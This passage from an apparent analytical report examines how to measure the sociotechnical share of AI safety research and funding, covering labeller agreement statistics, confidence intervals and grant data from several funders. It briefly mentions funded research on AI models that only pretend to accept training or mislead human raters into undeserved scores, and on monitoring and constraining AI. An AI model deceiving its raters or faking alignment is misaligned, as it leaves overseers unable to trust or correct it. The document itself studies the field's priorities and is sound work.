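A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The motivation test and the harm label have the same raw agreement (85%) but very different kappas. About 77% of the screened papers passed the motivation test, so two models that mostly answered "yes" would often agree by chance. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. The harm label divided the papers more evenly, so chance agreement was only about 50%, and the same calculation gives 0.70.

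Silva and Oduro also reported Gwet's AC1, which was 0.79 for the motivation test. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, which falls when a single label dominates. This avoids very low scores for labellers who seldom disagree, but can be misleading for a rare category. If two models each flagged 40 of 2,000 papers as sociotechnical and never chose the same paper, they would still agree on 96% of the corpus, because both would leave most papers unflagged. AC1 would also be about 0.96, while kappa would be slightly below zero. Anyone measuring a small share needs to know whether the models agree on the flagged papers, so kappa is more useful here and should be reported with the number of papers that both models flagged.

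A reported kappa may also be mislabelled. Roytburg and Miller give a kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. The two agreed on 111, which is exactly 92.5%, so the figure appears to be raw agreement, and the real kappa would be lower.

When the models disagreed, one author, Silva or Oduro, labelled the case by hand to find out which model was right. The human label matched the study's label in 96 of 131 cases (73%), including 29 of 34 disputes about the motivation test and 25 of 32 about harm. It matched in only 12 of 30 disputes about the first screen. That label still had the highest kappa in the table because the models rarely disagreed about it. The 73% doesn't measure accuracy across the corpus, because the author did not check the papers on which the models agreed.

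Both models could be wrong about those papers, and we have good reason to expect them to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used exam questions and older models, so its numbers don't transfer directly to labelling papers. But with a yes-or-no label, two models that are both wrong about a paper always agree. If both made all the mistakes in the 2,000-paper example, their kappa would be 1 and they would report the same false share of 4.5%.

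*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the count of 55,794 conference papers, used a model from the same family as Silva and Oduro's and nearly the same four classes, so similar results from the two studies are also weak evidence that either set of labels is accurate. The same caution applies to agreement between the two models that Strauss and colleagues used to sort testing papers.

### What a zero can show

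A count of zero seems to leave no room for error, but it is compatible with a range of true shares. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety among 80 from three companies. If the 80 are treated as a random sample of the companies' safety research, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from zero to about 4.6%. When the count is zero, the upper end has a simple formula, where n is the number of papers:

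upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

If none of 80 papers concerns multi-agent safety, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its share is 3.84 ÷ 83.84, or 4.6%. Even if 2% of the companies' safety research concerned multi-agent safety, a random sample of 80 papers would contain none about one time in five.

Delaney and colleagues tried to collect every eligible paper rather than a random sample, so the interval applies only if we treat the published papers as a sample of a larger body of research. The interval also doesn't account for multi-agent papers that the search missed or that the team put in another category.

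A larger corpus narrows the interval but doesn't correct labelling errors. None of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study named Black communities, which puts the upper limit for the share that do at 0.18%. But their labelling model sometimes missed abstracts that implied such a community, for example by mentioning "dark-skinned patients". If it caught only half of the relevant papers, the upper limit would roughly double.

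When a labeller is very poor, a count of zero may be almost no evidence that the true count is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that looked for failures in conversations between customers and AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that when such a model reports no failures, only independent human data can show how many there were. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't provide an estimate, because there are no flagged cases to correct.

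### A checklist for a credible count

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers who use a language model as a judge typically publish a single figure without a confidence interval. It recommends having people label some of the same items, using those labels to estimate the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, and publishing a corrected figure with a confidence interval. The same steps apply to a count of sociotechnical work.

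1. Hand-label a random sample of the whole corpus, including papers that the labeller did not flag. Two people should work separately, without seeing the model's labels, and resolve their disagreements from the full text.
2. Add extra flagged papers if the category is rare, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about six true cases at a share of 2%. Weight the results so that the extra papers don't distort the estimate, or read every flagged paper.
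3. Publish both error rates for each category, with the number of papers behind them. Report them separately for different sources, such as conferences and medical journals. An overall accuracy of 97% can hide a labeller that misses every sociotechnical paper.
4. Publish the codebook, keywords, exact prompts, model version and the label for each paper. The count of 55,794 papers does well on this point, since anyone can read its prompts and the model's reasoning, but it reports no error rates for its classifications.
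5. Give the raw share, the corrected share and an interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the sample.
6. Show a sensitivity range: recalculate the share with higher and lower error rates, with abstracts and full texts, and with one label and several. State whether the main conclusion holds throughout.

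## Dividing one funder's grants by type of work

Unlike a count of papers, a count of grants shows what a funder chose to support, sometimes years before a paper appears. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest for people who seek or give such funding. The two most relevant parts of Coefficient Giving's public database contain 232 grants for 2025, few enough for one person to read without a keyword search or a language model. But an entry may give little beyond the recipient, the date, the amount and a short title.

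### From a grants list to a percentage

The analyst downloads the funder's list of grants, keeps those filed under the relevant subject and chooses a period, preferably of completed years. The analyst then decides whether the total should include research, policy work and training for newcomers, because a type of work may make up a very different share of research funding than of all funding. Each remaining grant gets a category, and the analyst totals each category both in dollars and by number of grants. The two measures can differ because ten grants of $100,000 reflect ten decisions to support an area but total the same amount as one grant of $1 million.

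*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published in October 2024, followed most of this procedure for Open Philanthropy. The analyst downloaded the list of grants, kept those under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and set aside the policy grants. The analyst then gave the remaining grants labels such as evaluations, interpretability, robustness, forecasting or field building. The whole analysis took a few hours. In most cases the analyst chose the label from the grant's name alone, and warned that some labels were certainly wrong.

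By this count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants so far in 2024, of which 68%, about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for everything else had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024. The analyst worried that the funder was paying to learn when dangerous systems would arrive but spending very little on ways to make them safe.

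Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Because one call can determine the mix of grants for a whole year, the 68% figure is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

### Why this count can't give a sociotechnical share

The analyst wanted to know how much money went directly into making AI systems safe. The design suits that question but not a count of sociotechnical work, because excluding policy grants removed from both the numerator and the denominator many of the projects most likely to study institutions. Delaney and colleagues made a similar exclusion in their study of company papers.

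Including policy grants can greatly change the sociotechnical share. Suppose a funder gives $28 million for technical work and $20 million for policy, with $1 million of the technical money and $12 million of the policy money going to sociotechnical projects. The sociotechnical share is 13 ÷ 48, or 27%, with policy included and 1 ÷ 28, or about 4%, without it.

The labels also describe research areas rather than types of work. A grant labelled "Evaluations" could fund a set of exam questions for a chatbot or an experiment on how office staff use a chatbot's advice, and the grant's name would seldom show which.

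### The gap between $28 million and $168 million

Coefficient Giving has since published its own totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

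The 2024 total is six times the total in the grants analysis. Differences in date, scope and completeness could each explain part of the $140 million gap.

The analysis's October publication date probably explains little of the gap. Its full-year projection is about what results from scaling ten months of grants to twelve. The same adjustment would raise $28 million to about $34 million, which closes only $6 million of the gap. The adjustment would be too small if the funder approved many grants in the last weeks of the year, or if it entered grants in the database long after committing the money.

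Scope could explain much more, because Coefficient Giving's total includes security and fieldbuilding, which covers courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field. The analyst used a field-building label only for grants filed under one heading, so a training grant filed elsewhere would not have appeared. The missing policy grants are a less likely cause, since Coefficient Giving's description of its total doesn't mention policy either.

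Some grants may also have been missing from the database, as the 2025 figures suggest. The public list for the main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, has 189 grants worth $324.3 million. That is less than the $351 million Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, even though the list covers the whole fund. But some of the fieldbuilding money may be in a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, which lists another 43 grants worth $85.0 million, so the totals alone don't prove that any grants are missing.

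Dividing the $140 million among these causes would require matching the grants one by one. Until someone does that, the 68% share for evaluations applies only to the grants in the analysis. If the funder's $168 million includes all of those grants, the share of that total spent on evaluations could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other $140 million paid for them, to 95%, if all of it did.

### Large grants missing from the database

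The evidence that entries are missing is much stronger for 2026. Manifund checked the funder's announcements against the database and found three large awards that were missing from it as of 1 November. One is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant to date. The second is more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for its work on controlling untrusted AIs. The third is an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

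Together these three grants come to at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants that the main fund listed for 2026, which were worth $240.6 million. Anyone who downloaded the list that day would have missed the three grants. Because all three pay mainly for technical research, leaving them out would have overstated the sociotechnical share.

Existing entries can change too. In the two weeks to 1 October, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund thinks the funder re-dated or reclassified some grants. The same procedure could therefore give different answers a month apart, so analysts should publish a dated copy of the list with their results.

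### What the funder's calls for proposals ask for

Calls for proposals describe the work a funder wants in more detail than grant names do. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million and listed 21 research areas. Applicants could propose to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, test whether models only pretend to accept their training, or develop ways to interpret a model's internal workings. None of the 21 areas concerns how a particular organisation, sector or market uses AI.

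A few of the research areas come close to being sociotechnical. One is about models that mislead human raters into giving them undeserved scores. Another is about testing the arrangements companies could use to monitor and constrain AI systems. Under the codebook proposed earlier, a project in either area would count only if the researchers also studied the people doing the rating or monitoring.

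Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well, that it was not a ranking of the most important research, and that some money would go to other topics. It also pointed applicants to other funders, including the UK AI Security Institute's programme for systemic AI safety. So the absence of sociotechnical topics from one call doesn't show that the funder thought them unimportant.

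*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six subjects for a separate governance call: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Several of these are plainly about institutions. For example, a proposal for how AI companies should run safety tests identifies who would have to act, so it would meet the codebook's rule for policy work. *Request for Proposals*, a notice for a round that closed in January 2026, gives a typical funding range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

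But the governance call also includes work that may not involve people or organisations. Coefficient Giving lists model evaluations and cybersecurity for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as examples of technical AI governance, whereas the 2024 analysis treated evaluations as technical safety research. Similar projects could therefore be classed as either policy or research, depending on which team at the funder handled the application. The sociotechnical share would be too high if every governance grant were counted and too low if none were.

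The funder's own categories don't solve this. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divide its work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes both tests for dangerous capabilities and journalism about AI, and safeguards include both training methods and proposed laws. They say the funder concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and is often sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. The survey of how Romanian hospital staff check a chatbot's drafts would have been hard to fund under any of these headings. A low sociotechnical share at this funder would therefore reflect partly its choice of risks and partly a preference for studying models.

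Coefficient Giving's newest call, *Project Tailwind*, is more sociotechnical than its earlier technical call. Launched in September 2026, it invites people to found new AI safety organisations. It compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have certification authorities, incident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. That comparison is close to the system safety tradition. Each organisation could receive from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Manifund, so a handful of awards could change the funder's mix. The call describes what the funder hopes to support, so an analyst will have to wait for the grants to see what it actually funds.

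### The Fairness and Freedom tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes more detail about each award. In its grant rounds, a panel of reviewers called Recommenders advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Since 2024 it has run a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track alongside its Main Track. These tracks don't separate out spending on society and institutions, though their names suggest they might.

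The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides $34.33 million in two ways: by the track of the reviewers who recommended the money and by the track applicants asked to be considered for.

| Track | By reviewers | By applicants' request |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness only | $1.80 million (5%) | $3.60 million (10%) |
| Freedom only | $13.99 million (41%) | $1.11 million (3%) |
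| Both | – | $10.71 million (31%) |
| Main, or neither | $14.97 million (44%) | $18.91 million (55%) |
| Average of all reviewers' scores | $3.58 million (10%) | – |

The Fairness share is 5% based on what the Fairness reviewers recommended, but 42% based on all successful applications that asked for that track, including those that asked for both. The fund cautioned that the distinction between tracks was less meaningful in 2025 because reviewers had often crossed between them.

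The Fairness reviewers spread their $1.8 million across 21 entries in the list of recipients. The largest amounts were $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, and $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. Much of this would probably count as sociotechnical work. But FAR AI, which does technical safety research, also received $170,000, and smaller sums went to METR, which tests what models can do, and to a language-processing group in Toronto.

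The Freedom reviewers' choices were more mixed. They recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for mathematical work on alignment and now also for campaigning on AI policy, and $749,000 for a technology policy centre at RAND. They also recommended $161,000 for a network of theorists, under the headings "technical research" and "algorithm design". The Main Track's reviewers gave $958,000 to the AI Policy Institute and $400,000 to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Counting only the two special tracks as sociotechnical would therefore include some mathematics and leave out a good deal of policy work.

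The tracks have this result because the fund built them around values. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the fund wanted strong supporters of each value to apply and reviewers who share that value to judge their applications. The Fairness objectives in *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* include resisting monopolies in advanced AI and giving more people a say in how it is governed. The Freedom objectives include free speech, privacy and the right of territories to choose their own rules for technology. A reviewer who cares about all of these objectives can still conclude that a theorem about AI alignment would help most.

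In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more money than before and distributed it differently. It had planned $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. By mid-October it had recommended $63.13 million, according to Manifund, with $31.22 million from the Freedom Track, $13.49 million from the Main Track and $8.02 million from the Fairness Track. The remaining $10.40 million came from averaging the reviewers' scores. The Fairness reviewers' share rose from 5% to 13%. Determining whether sociotechnical work also gained would require labeling all 115 grants by what each recipient does.

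Both years' totals are recommended amounts, and some of the money may never be paid. In 2025, $9.7 million of the $34.33 million, or 28%, was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money from other donors.

### General support, regranting and awards for several years

Every grant purpose on the fund's 2025 list begins with "general support". A general support grant funds a whole organisation or programme, and the recipient decides how to spend it. Funders often prefer these grants because they let an organisation respond to events, but they give the analyst no specific project to label.

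Suppose a funder gives $1 million to sociotechnical projects, $6 million to model-centred projects and $3 million in general support to an organisation that spends a third of its budget on sociotechnical work. Labelling the organisation by its main activity gives a sociotechnical share of 10%. Dividing the $3 million by the organisation's budget split gives 20%. If the budget is not public, the share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Leaving the grant out gives 14%, but that covers only the project funding.

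Dividing by budget is the best of these methods when an organisation publishes its spending, but it can't show what the extra money from a grant made possible. For example, if the organisation's policy team already has its own donor, the grant may pay only for engineers.

Some recipients pass money on. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million in general support over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* notes that BlueDot's courses cover both technical safety and governance. By November 2026 BlueDot had also made 1,276 grants of its own, worth $9.15 million in total, for AI safety and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's list can only show the original award, so an analyst who wants to know what work the money paid for has to look at BlueDot's grants too, without counting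 the same dollars twice. The answer will still be inexact, because BlueDot has raised $71 million altogether and nobody outside can match each small grant to a donor.

A multi-year award can be counted in full in the year it is committed or spread over the years it covers. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, so its three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, counts in full in 2026. Spread evenly, it would be about $22.7 million a year. The BlueDot award would be either $25.6 million in 2025 or about $8.5 million in each of three years. Commitments are better for tracking what a funder decided in a given year, while annual spending is better for estimating how much work is under way.

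Press reports may mix one-year amounts with full-term totals. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put Redwood Research's grant at $36 million. Later that month, Coefficient Giving reported more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure could be one year of the same award, or the grant may have grown. An analyst who entered both figures as separate grants would add $36 million of technical funding that might not exist.

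### When one grant changes the share

Large awards are now common enough to affect how a funder's total divides by type of work. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026. The $160 million for Resolution equals nearly half of what the funder committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

Take that year's $351 million and suppose that 15% of it, or $52.65 million, paid for sociotechnical work. The 15% is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure. Now add a single technical grant of $160 million:

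52.65 ÷ (351 + 160) = 10.3%

The share falls by almost a third, although the funder has not cut any sociotechnical projects. The funder would have to add about $28 million in sociotechnical grants to bring the share back to 15%. The next table shows how the result depends on how an analyst treats the large grant.

| Case | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the large grant | $52.65 million ÷ $351 million | 15.0% |
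| Technical grant, counted in full | $52.65 million ÷ $511 million | 10.3% |
| Technical grant, spread over five years | $52.65 million ÷ $383 million | 13.7% |
| The same $160 million for sociotechnical work | $212.65 million ÷ $511 million | 41.6% |
| By number, if 30 of 200 grants were sociotechnical | 30 ÷ 201 grants | 14.9% |

A single large grant hardly changes the share of grants by number, so that share is a useful check on the share of dollars. But it counts a $20,000 travel grant the same as a grant for a new research institute. Publishing both shares, along with the dollar share excluding the largest grant, would let readers see whether a change in the funder's spending came from many grants or just one.

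The sociotechnical share can also fall when the portfolio grows without any single huge award. If sociotechnical funding stayed at $52.65 million while the portfolio grew to $1 billion, its share would drop by two-thirds, to about 5%, even though those projects would have as much money as before.

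## Adding up the money across funders

To measure the share of the field's money that goes to sociotechnical work, an analyst has to classify every funder's grants and combine the results. That involves listing the funders, collecting their grants, converting currencies, assigning multi-year awards to years and removing money that appears twice. The result depends largely on which funders are included, because funders specialise. Donors who worry about catastrophe fund a lot of model-centred research, while foundations concerned with jobs and schools fund more work on people and institutions.

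*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an early estimate, charted donations by the main funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. It excluded smaller funds, academic grants, individual donations and spending by AI companies, so its totals were probably too low.

### A history built from 79 grants

A dataset published in 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a publication or a grant. Its 79 itemised grants are worth about $764 million. Fieldbuilding received $326.1 million of this, or 43%. Evaluations received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, and interpretability received about $1 million.

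The interpretability figure shows how much a list of 79 grants can miss, because companies pay for much of that research themselves and general support grants fund more of it without listing it separately.

The fieldbuilding figure depends heavily on one entry, the £100 million (about $125 million at the dataset's exchange rate) that the British government set aside for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models, so another analyst might count this money as evaluations. Fieldbuilding would then fall from 43% to 26% of the total, and evaluations would rise from 13% to 29%.

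Government programmes make up 44% of the money, and the compiler added many of them late in the project. Without them, the total would be about $425 million. Some of these entries are announced budgets, which may differ from what the governments eventually spend. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants add up to $177 million, while its annual totals add up to about $305 million. The compiler kept the two series separate because combining them would count the same dollars twice.

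The dataset also includes governance funding, which rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023. The two 2023 figures add up to $43 million, close to the dataset's figure of $46 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year, so they may mainly reflect one funder's spending.

The published series also skips 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Counting the whole grant in 2019 would make that the peak year for governance, at three times the 2023 figure. Spreading it evenly would add $11 million to each year from 2019 to 2023 and bring governance to $29.4 million in 2023, ahead of technical safety. The 46-fold rise from 2018 to 2023 is arithmetically correct but gives a misleading impression of steady growth from almost nothing.

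The compiler warns that the number of events in a category reflects how many were collected, not how many happened. The dataset has 82 non-grant events from 2024 to mid-2026 and five from 2005 to 2012, but the compiler also searched the recent years in far more detail. The warning applies to the money too, because most of the evaluations total comes from Canadian, Australian and European government programmes found in a late search.

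None of the dataset's 18 categories is specifically for sociotechnical work. Governance comes closest, but it would include a technical method for verifying compliance with a treaty and exclude a study of how nurses check a chatbot's drafts.

### The largest funders in 2026

Manifund's bulletin has more recent estimates of philanthropic funding. The table shows them as of 1 November 2026, with the five smallest funders combined.

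| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the funder publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | A grants list with some large gaps |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No list of its AI resilience grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Few details by fund |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A grants page |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Some recipients, no totals |
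| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Each recommended grant |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | No results yet from its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | A small part of its grants |
| Five others | $17 million | $53 million | Varies |
| Sum of rows | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

On these figures, giving will more than triple in a year. Coefficient Giving's share of the total will fall from 72% to 54%, although its giving will more than double. The money is more concentrated among donors than among funders. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round, and he contributed to Lightcone Commons, a new service that runs grant rounds for several donors.

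Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some rows include money for other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give this year across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, so some of it may go to biosecurity. The $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the fund's whole total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined the websites of 89 organisations the fund supported, assigned each organisation one or two causes, and put 86% of the money under AI.

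The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest obstacle to splitting the total by type of work. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Five months later, it had not published a list of them. The foundation describes the programme as supporting "practical technical solutions", which suggests much of the money will go to engineering. But a grant to study how chatbots affect teenagers would be sociotechnical, and outsiders can't tell how many such grants there are.

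The OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons together account for $295 million of the expected 2026 total. Assuming 10% of the other funders' money, about $156 million, goes to sociotechnical work, the share for all the funders in the table depends on how that $295 million is spent. It could range from 8%, if none of the $295 million goes to sociotechnical work, to 24%, if all of it does.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database that covers more funders and a longer period. By November 2026 it listed $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. It had listed $2.8 billion when it opened in August, but it had since added about 100 funders, so some of the increase must come from better collection. Manifund says that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. Trace also includes guessed totals for funders that don't report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical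 Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, it estimates $47 million since 2023 but itemises only 9% of that. Guessed totals help in estimating the size of the field, but nobody can sort them into types of work.

### Two British programmes

Britain seems to offer an easier comparison because its AI Security Institute (AISI) has run separate grants programmes for systemic AI safety and alignment. AISI's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), says the systemic grants "will fund sociotechnical research".

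Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports an initial pot of £4 million for about 20 projects. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports a matching outcome, with 20 projects winning up to £200,000 each. AISI did not list the individual amounts, so £4 million is the most these grants could total. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

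4 ÷ (4 + 27) = 13%

The systemic share is higher by number of projects, at 25%, because the alignment grants are larger on average. Neither figure is the share of sociotechnical work, because not all the systemic projects are sociotechnical. Judging by the titles and AISI's short descriptions, seven of the 20 clearly are, five clearly aren't, and the other eight could be classified either way. If each of the 20 received £200,000, sociotechnical work would make up between 5% and 10% of the £31 million. The Alignment Project could raise that share, since it invites researchers from fields such as cognitive science, and some of its grants may be for studies of how people supervise AI.

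The two totals have also changed for different reasons. The British government first announced up to £8.5 million for systemic safety in May 2024, in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The first phase was meant to identify ideas for larger grants in a second phase, which AISI does not appear to have opened. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million as more partners joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This growth lowered the systemic share from 21% to 13% without any cut to the systemic grants. Because some of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies, philanthropic funds and foreign public bodies, the comparison doesn't show how the British government divides its own spending.

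In February 2026, the government expected a second alignment round to open that summer. By August, AISI considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The 13% therefore describes two closed rounds, awarded about a year apart, rather than a continuing policy.

A comparison of these two programmes also omits most of the British money. AISI runs a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the fund's priorities. AISI also employs researchers, some of whom study how AI influences people. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, another public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its aims are mainly mathematical, but ARIA's *Funded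 projects* mentions teams working on "sociotechnical integration", so the programme isn't wholly model-centred.

In October 2026, the government announced a package of about £600 million. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for AISI, £130 million for cyber defences and £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. Nobody has published how AISI's £120 million is divided between testing, alignment and systemic work.

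The next table shows how the British share changes depending on which programmes are counted. It treats all the systemic grants as one category and uses announced amounts.

| Programmes counted | Calculation (£ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants and the Alignment Project at its launch | 4 ÷ 19 | 21% |
| The same two after more partners joined | 4 ÷ 31 | 13% |
| The same two, with all £8.5 million planned for systemic grants | 8.5 ÷ 35.5 | 24% |
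| The two programmes and Safeguarded AI | 4 ÷ 90 | 4% |
| Those three and the new economic research | 27 ÷ 113 | 24% |

Adding the £130 million for cyber defences to the original pair would raise the systemic share to 83%. The cyber money could count under AISI's definition of systemic safety, which includes protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, but perhaps very little of it would pay for studies of people or organisations.

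Some funders give computing time instead of money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about $50 million a year, compared with roughly $36 million for the whole Alignment Project. Computing time is more useful for experiments on models than for interviews with hospital staff, so including it would probably lower the sociotechnical share. The supplier also sets its stated value, and adding it to cash grants makes the total harder to interpret.

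### Foundations outside the safety field

Some of the largest American foundations fund work on how AI affects people but don't call it AI safety. Ten of them, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Omidyar Network, founded Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its September 2026 call for proposals covers education, work and the economy, and the humanities and arts. Applicants can propose to influence how AI is governed, build AI on a community's own terms, or challenge AI that doesn't serve the community.

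Much of this would meet the codebook's definition of sociotechnical work. For example, a union that negotiates rules for an AI scheduling system is trying to change the system together with the workplace around it. But a project that helps artists use AI may have nothing to do with preventing harm, and would then belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of a safety share. Someone would have to read the grants to decide how much of the $500 million to count.

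Few grants are available to read so far. In May 2026 the pooled fund awarded $8 million and set aside $10 million for a later open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The foundations also make their own grants towards the same goals. Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, describes these as part of the initiative and gives MacArthur's first $10 million as an example.

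The calculations below add Humanity AI's money in several ways to the $1,852 million that Manifund's funders may give in 2026, to show how much Humanity AI could matter. They again assume that 10% of the $1,852 million is for sociotechnical work.

| Treatment of Humanity AI | Calculation ($ million) | Sociotechnical share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 185 ÷ 1,852 | 10% |
| Only the $8 million awarded from the pool in May, all sociotechnical | 193 ÷ 1,860 | 10% |
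| One-fifth of the pledge, half of it sociotechnical | 235 ÷ 1,952 | 12% |
| One-fifth of the pledge, all of it sociotechnical | 285 ÷ 1,952 | 15% |
| The whole pledge entered in 2026, all of it sociotechnical | 685 ÷ 2,352 | 29% |

The 29% figure is a mistake unless other funders' multi-year pledges are also counted in full. A reasonable treatment raises the share by two to five percentage points. The effect would have been larger a year earlier, when the total was less than a third as big.

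A foundation's name isn't enough to classify its grants. The Packard Foundation, one of Humanity AI's founders, is outside the usual list of safety funders, but it has given $450,000 in safety money to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to discuss reducing AI's risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 part of that money under democracy, rights and governance.

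The reverse happens at the OpenAI Foundation, which gives to many causes besides safety. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the People-First AI Fund is distributing $50 million to 163 American nonprofits. The recipients offer community services, arts or journalism, and can decide whether to use AI and which tools to try. These grants are about AI and society, but most seem intended to help organisations benefit from AI, so counting all $50 million as sociotechnical safety work would overstate the funding for it.

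National research councils are harder still to include because they may file their studies of AI in medicine, law, education and labour economics under those subjects. They also fund technical safety research, so an analyst who added only their social research would inflate the sociotechnical share. The US National Science Foundation put $20 million into a programme on safe learning systems, and is now working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on awards of about $1.5 million each for university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Trace's published list of sources includes AISI but no research council and none of Humanity AI's ten founders, although some of the founders' grants may enter the database through American tax filings. Nobody appears to have produced a total that covers both the social and technical research the councils fund.

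### What companies spend on their own research

How AI companies divide their internal safety spending by type of work is unknown, and that split could easily outweigh the differences discussed so far. Reuters put Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses at more than $12 billion. One percent of that is over $120 million, which is more than most of the funders in Manifund's table expect to give this year.

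Suppose, for illustration, that the companies together spent $600 million on safety research, all of it model-centred. Adding this to the $1,852 million would reduce a 10% sociotechnical share to 7.6%. The companies' publications make a low sociotechnical share of their spending plausible, but publications are a poor guide to budgets because training a large model for an experiment may cost far more than surveying users.

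Even an insider might struggle to produce the figure. Training on people's preferences improves both safety and the product, so an accountant could assign the same computing and salary costs to either. A team that watches for misuse may study real users every day without publishing anything or describing its work as research.

Companies are also becoming donors, which will change the list of funders again. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). Its effect on the sociotechnical share will depend on what the fund supports.

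### Counting each dollar once

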